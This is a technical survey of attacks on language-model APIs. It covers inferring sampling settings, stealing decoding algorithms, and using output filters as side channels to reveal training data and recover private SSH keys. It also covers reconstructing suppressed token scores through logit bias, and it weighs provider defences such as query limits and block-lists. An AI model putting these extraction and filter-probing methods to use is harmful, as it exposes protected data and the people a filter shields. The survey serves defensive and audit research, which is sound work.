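A token's absence from sampled output suggests suppression only when the observer has good reason to expect the token. Suppose a token never appears in 299 draws. If its unfiltered probability is 0.01, this result is about 20 times as likely under a hard mask as under no filter. If its unfiltered probability is 0.0001, an unfiltered model would also omit it 97% of the time, so the result is almost no evidence of a mask.

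Even without a filter, a model may give some answers much less often than common sense suggests. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probabilities of answers to requests for a random number, using 18 families of open-weight models with no content filter. Models trained to follow instructions gave multiples of ten, excluding the ends of the range, at most 12% of the probability that a uniform choice would give them. They almost never chose the lowest or highest number. The corresponding base models, which had not had this training, gave multiples of ten roughly their uniform share. Somebody who asks a chat model for a random number from 1 to 100 might expect to see 50 about once in every 100 answers, but never seeing it in 299 answers would tell them very little about filters.

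Ansari also had to switch off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models. With it on, the smallest model began its response 99.97% of the time with a marker that opens the reasoning, so sampling one token would reveal nothing about the number it would choose. An observer of such a model has to sample the reasoning before the number in every draw.

### Inferring top-k and top-p from text

A token may also be missing because of ordinary truncation, so it helps to know the server's sampling settings. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows how to infer them by counting distinct outputs.

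With top-k sampling at k = 40, a prompt can produce only 40 different next words, even if thousands would fit. One way to find k is to draw words in batches of 100 from each of two prompts, one asking for random nouns and the other for random adverbs. Sampling stops when both prompts have produced the same number of different words and each of those words has appeared at least twice. If all 40 words were equally likely, about 300 draws would have at least a 97.5% chance of finding them all.

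Top-p sampling keeps a different number of words for each prompt, so counts that differ between prompts suggest top-p. To estimate p, the researchers drew 3,000 words from each of two prompts, one to be completed with a month and the other with a day in March. If seven different months appear, the estimate of p is the total probability of the seven most likely months in a model with a known distribution. The final estimate is the average of the results from the two prompts.

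Ippolito and colleagues tested this on systems they had configured themselves, with k between 1 and 500 or p between 0 and 1. The table shows how often the estimates were close.

| Model under test | k within 5 | p within 0.05, GPT-2 as the known model | p within 0.05, GPT-3 as the known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 76% | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 80% | 82% | 7% |
| BLOOM 3B | 71% | 77% | 7% |
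| Pythia 2.7B | 81% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | Not tested | 23% | 51% |

The estimates of k were exactly right in 0% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, and were less accurate when k was above 300. The paper also reports average errors of 0.9 to 2.3, but overestimates and underestimates may have cancelled out in these averages. For GPT-2 XL, the reported average is 0.9, yet 20% of the estimates missed by more than 5, so the average distance from the true k must be above 1.

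The estimates of p depended heavily on the choice of known model. An observer without log-probabilities from the system under test has to use another model's distribution instead, and if the two models match poorly, the estimate can be badly wrong.

ChatGPT was harder to test because of rate limits and because it turned each prompt into a conversation before passing it to the model. When the researchers repeatedly asked it to report the roll of a 20-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Four prompts, with 115 to 500 draws each, gave estimates of p from 0.74 to 0.86, averaging 0.81. The researchers couldn't check these estimates against the true setting.

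Later work gives more reason to doubt the ChatGPT estimate. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of 200 calls. The model's probabilities were already concentrated on a few answers before sampling. Ansari found the same in open-weight models, where top-p sampling at 0.95 typically added only 0.035 to the distance from a uniform distribution, on a scale from 0 to almost 1. ChatGPT's missing die rolls could therefore have come from its training, truncation or both. Ippolito and colleagues had warned that a change in training data could produce similar biases.

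Providers may also publish the setting. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that the default top-p in its API had changed from 0.999 to 0.99. Top-p sampling at 0.99 removes tokens whose combined probability is at most 1%, so it can't explain the absence of any token whose unfiltered probability is above 1%.

A filter could also cause errors in the inference. Suppose the server keeps the 40 most likely words and then masks one common adverb. The adverb prompt would produce 39 different words and the noun prompt 40, so the method would misclassify top-k sampling as top-p. If the server applied the mask first, both counts would be 40.

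*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack, developed at about the same time, that also covers temperature, beam search and combinations of settings. In tests on GPT models to which the researchers had added the decoding procedures themselves, the attack identified the type of procedure almost perfectly, at a cost of $0.80 to $40 for the four versions of GPT-3. But the attacker has to know the probabilities that the two most likely tokens had before decoding. If the API withholds log-probabilities, the attacker has to get these probabilities elsewhere, such as from an open-weight copy of the model. The researchers also tested a defence that shifted the inferred temperature and p by about 0.1 on average without much effect on text quality.

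### How a filter can expose its own list

These methods detect a filter, whereas *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use one to find out what was in a model's training data. The paper studies systems that prevent a model from repeating its training data word for word. Before emitting a token, such a system checks whether the token would complete a sequence of a certain length that occurs in the training data. If so, it emits the most likely token that would not. This is a hard mask whose targets depend on the training data.

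The attacker can send prompts and read the responses but has no access to the weights or log-probabilities. The attacker is also assumed to know that a filter exists and how it works.

If such a system ever produces a sequence of the blocked length, that sequence can't be in the training data. Proving the opposite is harder because, once again, a missing text could mean that the filter blocked it or that the model was unlikely to write it. The researchers dealt with this in two ways:

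- If users can switch the filter off, the attacker compares the responses with and without it. A passage that appears only when the filter is off must be in the training data.
- If the filter is always on, the attacker arranges the prompt so that a capable model would almost certainly continue with the passage. If it still doesn't, the filter is the likely reason.

The comparison is conclusive only if the filter matches text exactly and the server gives the same response to the same request. With random sampling, the attacker would have to count repeated responses.

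Debenedetti and colleagues tested the approach on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with a filter that users could switch off. They took code that developers had added to a popular public project at different times and tested whether Copilot would reproduce it with the filter on. Copilot reproduced all code added after October 2021, so they concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around then. That date matched the cutoff for other OpenAI models, such as text-davinci-003. The test misclassified some older code, probably in part because Copilot's filter seemed to block approximate matches as well as exact ones. The attack worked even though GitHub had not published the details of the filter.

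In their other experiment, they built a filter for three GPT-Neo models, ranging from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, that blocked every 20-token sequence in the training data. They then added 1,000 private OpenSSH keys, long random strings that give access to computers, to the filter's list. The models had never seen these keys. The attacker knew only the standard header that begins each key file, and tested possible next tokens one at a time. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys with each model, using an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries depending on the model.

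The test for each token was more than 99.9% accurate, but there were over 10,000 possible tokens at each position. An error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten wrong candidates alongside the right one. The attack therefore tried the more common tokens first and followed each surviving candidate until no next token passed the test.

Training the model with differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the filter checks the training data directly. Adding one document to that data can make a possible output impossible, however little the model learned from the document. Debenedetti and colleagues offered no specific fix for output filters, but they called for privacy analysis of the whole system. They left open how to formally guarantee privacy for a system that includes a filter.

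The same weakness can affect filters that protect other kinds of lists. Anyone who can recognise a block can test whether a text is on the list. A fixed refusal is easy to recognise, but to detect a silent substitution, the observer must know what the model would otherwise have written. The harm depends on the list. Revealing that a filter protects a famous novel does little harm, but a filter that blocks the names of people who have asked for privacy could reveal who asked.

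An attacker normally can't guess a long secret, such as a whole private key. The filter in the experiment made guessing feasible because it checked short, overlapping sequences. An attacker who knew 19 tokens had to guess only the next one, and each confirmed token helped to test the one after it.

### What log-probabilities add

The experiment with the keys separates what the filter reveals from what the model's probabilities reveal, because the GPT-Neo models had never seen the keys. Their raw log-probabilities would have given no useful information about the keys, so the whole leak came from the filter's behaviour.

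If the API had returned processed log-probabilities for the full vocabulary, the forbidden token's would have been minus infinity, and one request per token of the key would have been enough. A key contains at most a few hundred tokens, so by this derivation the attacker would have needed a few hundred requests instead of about 340,000. Log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens would rarely have helped, because the forbidden token usually wouldn't have ranked that high even without the filter.

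Other attacks that need only the returned tokens, such as using logit bias to measure scores or watching near-ties for changes, also recover what a processed log-probability would show, but they take many requests instead of one or a few. Withholding processed values therefore mainly increases the number of requests an observer needs. Withholding raw values hides the model's unfiltered probabilities, which the observer could then get only from another source or, in some cases, by calculating them from the filtered scores.

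The number of samples needed rises fastest for long passages, because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The table applies the formula for a 95% chance of seeing a passage at least once, assuming every token has the same probability given the ones before it.

| Probability of each token | Draws for a 50-token passage | Draws for a 200-token passage |
|---|---|---|
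| 0.99 | 4 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 85,000 |
| 0.90 | 580 | 4.2 billion |
| 0.50 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁶⁰ |

A passage that the model has memorised almost perfectly may appear after a few attempts, but sampling soon becomes impractical for passages it has memorised less well. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a provider could limit requests so that extracting a passage takes more attempts than a user can make. If a hard mask removes even one of the passage's tokens whenever it comes up, the complete passage will never appear. An API that returns log-probabilities for text supplied by the user could give the passage's probability in a single request.

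An observer can also sample one token at a time, so that the whole sequence doesn't have to come out right in a single draw. If the right token has a probability of 0.90 at each of 200 positions, four draws per position have a 98% chance of producing it at least once at every position. That takes 800 draws instead of 4.2 billion, but the API must let the observer supply the preceding text, and the observer must be able to recognise the right token before moving on.

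## What can a provider change, and what would users lose?

Withholding log-probabilities is the most drastic change a provider can make. Users would lose less from other changes, but most of those were designed to protect the model's parameters, and some do little to hide a filter.

| Change | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read values after the filter | Reading A's unfiltered probability | Comparison with a reference | Misleading confidence at filtered steps |
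| Use a hard mask that user settings can't alter | Undoing the filter with bias or temperature | Whatever the returned values show | Almost none |
| Withhold values only when the filter acts | Reading the values at that step | The fact that the filter acted | Gaps in the data |
| Withhold values always | All direct readings | Counting repeated responses | Confidence scores and cheap monitoring |
| Forbid logit bias together with log-probabilities | Cheap access to tokens off the list | Everything already on the list | Scoring a chosen set of answers |
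| Replace logit bias with a block-list | Raising a suppressed token | Finding gaps by blocking other tokens | Steering towards chosen tokens |
| Limit queries | Long searches | Checks that take a few requests | Some repetitive but legitimate uses |
| Change the output layer | Reconstruction from surviving tokens | Raw values and comparisons | A larger or newly trained model |
| Suppress content through training | A mismatch between values and text | Whatever the model still knows | Retraining and possible side effects |

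### Reading after the filter and protecting the mask

A provider can hide A's unfiltered probability by recording log-probabilities after the mask, without including the user's settings in the returned values. The server can mask A, record the log-probabilities, add the user's logit bias, mask A again, and then apply temperature and truncation. The second mask takes little computation and keeps A blocked even if a user setting replaces its score instead of adding to it. It should come before truncation, which might otherwise leave A as the only token.

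A logit offset is harder to protect because a user's logit bias can cancel it, whichever the server applies first. Raising the temperature also weakens an offset applied before it. With A's logit lowered by 4, A has a probability of 0.026 at temperature 1 and 0.080 at temperature 2. Applying the offset after temperature would reduce the probability at temperature 2 to 0.012, but the user could still cancel the offset with logit bias. A hard mask keeps A's probability at zero in all these cases.

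### Withholding values

A provider might return log-probabilities except at steps where the filter acts. This hides A's probability but reveals that the filter acted, which an observer would otherwise need a reference distribution or a mismatch to establish. Debenedetti and colleagues compare their attacks on filters to attacks on encryption that exploit error messages, and a blank list of log-probabilities would work like an error message. In their experiment with private keys, the attacker had to infer each block from what the model wrote, but a blank list would confirm it directly.

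The provider could make the signal less precise by withholding log-probabilities for every response on a sensitive topic, whether or not the filter removed anything. An observer would then learn that the topic is sensitive, but not the step at which the filter acted. Withholding log-probabilities at random steps would also help, within the usual limits of random masking.

Withholding all values removes this signal, but it isn't enough if the API still accepts logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the model image needs to search for only about $d$ scores per output instead of one for every token. The image takes a lot of work to find, but the attacker can publish it for others to reuse. The most efficient search that Carlini and colleagues tested without log-probabilities took 3.7 requests per score, or about 15,000 requests for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.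 An observer could then calculate A's original logit, under the same conditions as any reconstruction from the surviving tokens.

### Restricting logit bias

Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost about a tenth as much when the attacker could use both logit bias and log-probabilities, so they suggest forbidding requests that use both. This would stop a user from lifting unlikely tokens onto a short list, but a suppressed token already at the top of a raw list would still be visible.

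OpenAI's own fix stopped the bias from affecting the returned values, but it also kept ordinary users from choosing which tokens the list showed. The person who reported the change in *Logit_bias does not work now* had been adding a bias of 100 to a few tokens so that the list would show only those. A developer who scores multiple-choice answers might do this to see the probability of every option. A longer list partly makes up for the loss. In another forum thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user observed in March 2024 that biased tokens now stayed on the list, but that the API could return 20 tokens instead of 5.

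Carlini and colleagues also propose replacing logit bias with a block-list of tokens that the model may not produce. Users could then lower a token's score but not raise it, so they couldn't reverse a provider's finite penalty. They would lose other uses of logit bias that the researchers mention, such as shifting a model's output to imitate fine-tuning.

Carlini and colleagues write that a block-list would still prevent their attack, but this depends on when the server reads the log-probabilities it returns. If it reads them after applying the block-list, a user can block the 20 tokens returned, read the next 20, and correct for the known probability of the blocked ones. With a limit of 300 blocked tokens, this reveals at most 320 values, fewer than the 4,097 needed for reconstruction. Without a limit, it could reveal values for the whole vocabulary. Even if the API returns only text, a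 user can request greedy decoding and block each chosen token in turn. The tokens then appear in order of probability, except for masked tokens, which never appear.

Removing logit bias altogether would be more effective. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API that doesn't offer it. They also warned that removing it could make an API much less useful, since customers use it to block unwanted words and control the text.

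### Query limits and abuse detection

To reconstruct a full output, an attacker needs at least as many scores for one prompt as there are numbers in the model's hidden state (its hidden size). Carlini and colleagues therefore consider limiting logit-bias requests for each prompt to a fifth of some chosen hidden size, or 819 requests for a size of 4,096. They use a fifth because each request returns a list of five tokens. If each request returned 20 tokens and one served as a reference, it would give 19 new scores, so the limit for the same hidden size would have to be about 215.

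The limit must not depend on the model's true hidden size, or it would reveal that size. The provider also has to store past requests and count them across all accounts, because an attacker can open many. However, Debenedetti and colleagues show that filters which pool requests from different users can reveal what those users asked. With a shared limit, for instance, if someone tried a prompt and found its allowance already used, they would know that somebody else had sent it.

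These limits are too high to hide that a filter exists. A mismatch under greedy decoding can show up in one request, and comparing it with a saved reference takes only one more. Limits are more useful against long searches, such as testing a whole vocabulary for masked tokens or recovering a private key. Each rewording of the prompt gives an observer a new allowance, so a provider would also need a limit per account.

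A provider could look for suspicious patterns in requests instead of counting them, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade such detectors. The detectors might also flag legitimate users. For example, an auditor who sends the letter "x" every hour to check for model changes behaves much like an attacker.

### A different output layer

Reconstructing A from the surviving tokens works only because the hidden state is much shorter than the list of logits. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output layer in two, with a nonlinear step between the parts and an intermediate layer larger than the vocabulary, but they consider this inefficient. For a vocabulary of 100,000, the last part would need more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary output layer with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

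Finlayson and colleagues suggest other architectures, including models that process bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a hidden state of ordinary size is no longer a bottleneck. They call this the most expensive of their proposals because the provider has to train a new model, although it would avoid some problems caused by large vocabularies.

Either change would prevent reconstruction from the model image, and an observer could no longer detect an auxiliary model by counting dimensions. But A would still appear in raw log-probabilities and not in processed ones.

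### Suppressing content through training

A provider can train the model itself to give A a lower probability. The server then has no separate unfiltered distribution to expose, and the raw log-probabilities are consistent with the generated text. The lower probability does not establish that training removed the content from the model.

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) propose a measure of how hard it is to make an API reproduce protected text. An API is $(l,b)$-inextractable if an attacker needs at least $2^b$ requests on average to obtain any protected passage of $l$ tokens.

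They assume an unusually strong attacker who already knows the passage and can choose the best sampling settings for every token. If the right token ranks $r$th, the attacker sets top-k sampling to $r$ and raises the temperature until all $r$ tokens are almost equally likely. The right token then has a probability of $1/r$, and the probability of the passage is the product of these fractions:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_t}, \qquad b = -\log_2 p$$

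Suppose the right token ranks first at 45 positions in a 50-token passage and second at the other five. The passage has a probability of 1/32, so $b$ is 5 and the attacker needs 32 requests on average.

The estimate also depends on how many log-probabilities the API returns. If the right token would be on the returned list, Liu and colleagues use $1/r$, where $r$ is the token's rank. Otherwise, they use its ordinary probability. In the five-token example, lowering A's logit by 4 puts A in fifth place with a probability of 0.026. The estimate for A is then 5 requests if the API returns five tokens and 39 if it returns two.

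That difference overstates the protection, because a user who sees a shorter list can still set top-k to 5 and raise the temperature. The user just has to guess the setting instead of reading A's rank from the list. A provider could prevent this by also fixing the sampling settings.

Liu and colleagues tested training-based defences on passages from BookSum, a collection of books and summaries, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At $b = 32$, or about 4.3 billion requests, they rated 20% of the passages as extractable from the original model. They then tested Tulu 3, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, after further training with ParaPO, which discourages verbatim copying. The share fell to 0.4%, and to 0.03% when they also assumed limits on the API. These figures are estimates based on how the models ranked the correct tokens, not counts of passages extracted from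 a live service.

The results support combining training with API restrictions, but they only measure copying. A model that no longer recites a passage may still know its content and be able to paraphrase it. Liu and colleagues found that texts close to an extractable passage also tend to be more extractable, so a large enough reduction in the passage's extractability should also reduce theirs on average. This reasoning applies to small edits of the passage, but gives little reason to expect the same for a summary of its facts.

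Their measure also leaves out the risk from raw log-probabilities, because it counts a passage as extracted only if the API generates it. A hard mask that always removed a token from the passage would make $b$ infinite, but a raw list could still show the removed token at the top. The observer could copy it into the next prompt and continue from there.

Replacing a filter with training has other drawbacks. Somebody who has the old model can compare it with the new one, and unlearning can damage the model's performance on unrelated prompts. A provider can add an entry to a block list at once, but removing another book from the model requires another round of training and testing.

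### What users do with log-probabilities

OpenAI's archived tutorial demonstrates several uses of log-probabilities, starting with classification. GPT-4o mini sorted a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra into one of four categories. It gave "Art" a probability of 97.23% and "Sports" 1.39%. A company could accept high-probability classifications automatically and send the rest to a person.

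Another example checks whether a retrieved article contains enough information to answer a question. This can reduce invented answers, but high confidence doesn't mean the model is right. For two questions the article only partly covered, GPT-4o answered "False" to one with 99.14% confidence and "True" to the other with 99.59%. The tutorial also uses log-probabilities to decide when to offer an autocomplete suggestion and to compare the model's overall confidence in different responses.

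A content filter would rarely affect words such as "Art" or "True", so these users would lose almost nothing if the API returned filtered values. They would lose more if those values also reflected truncation. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep only "Art" and report it at 100%, hiding the uncertainty the developer wanted to measure. Providers therefore have a reason to record values after the filter but before the user's sampling settings are applied.

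Filtered values can mislead users at steps where the filter acts. When the filter masks A, the API reports a probability of 0.534 for B, although the model assigned B only 0.218 and ranked A higher. If A was correct and B was wrong, a user who relied on the reported probability would be more likely to accept B.

Log-probabilities also help outsiders check that a provider hasn't changed a model. Chauvin and colleagues note that developers, researchers and regulators rely on a named model staying the same. They cite three incidents in 2025 when X users received a version of the Grok chatbot with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

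Without log-probabilities, an auditor can still watch which token is returned when the top candidates are nearly tied, as Chauvin and colleagues did in their later study. This method is still cheap, but it needs a temperature at or near zero. A provider that fixed the temperature at 1 to make extraction harder would block it. A provider that withheld log-probabilities and fixed its sampling settings would leave outsiders with slower and less sensitive checks.

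### Accountability and confidentiality

Finlayson and colleagues argue that the benefits of access to a model's outputs outweigh the harm to providers. Customers can detect unannounced updates, and an auditor can check which model an API serves without seeing its weights. The same methods can expose a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence. In their view, knowing the size of a hidden state doesn't let a competitor copy the output layer or improve its own model, and the attacks that full outputs make cheaper already existed.

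The two main reasons providers give for secrecy are competition and safety, which Carlini and colleagues quote from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Models are expensive to train, and someone who knows more about a model can attack it more easily. Carlini and colleagues see no immediate practical consequence of learning the output layer, but worry that later work could extend their attack to more of the model.

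Both arguments are about the model's design, but a filter changes who might be harmed. If the filter removes the names of people who asked for privacy, a leak harms those people rather than the provider, and they gain little from a customer's ability to detect updates. The argument that a competitor has little use for a hidden dimension doesn't apply either, because the identity of A may itself be the secret.

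Providers have a weaker case for hiding a filter's existence than for hiding its entries. Hiding its existence doesn't protect anyone named on the filter's list if the list leaks, and it would let a provider suppress criticism of its own products without customers knowing. Debenedetti and colleagues assume in most of their attacks that the attacker knows which filters a system uses, partly because such secrets are unlikely to last. A provider that makes the same assumption can disclose the filter and its general purpose, and concentrate on protecting the entries.

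Accountability also doesn't require raw log-probabilities. They stay the same when a provider adds a filter, so they are worse than processed values both for this kind of audit and for the people the filter protects.

Processed values still carry a risk when the main model has open weights. The provider can't keep what the model has learned secret, because anyone can run it without the filter. Comparing the unfiltered model's values with the API's also reveals which parts the provider chose to suppress. The public may have a good reason to know that a famous novel is suppressed, but if the filter covers a list of private individuals, the provider has a good reason to withhold log-probabilities from all responses about named people, even though developers would lose confidence scores for them.
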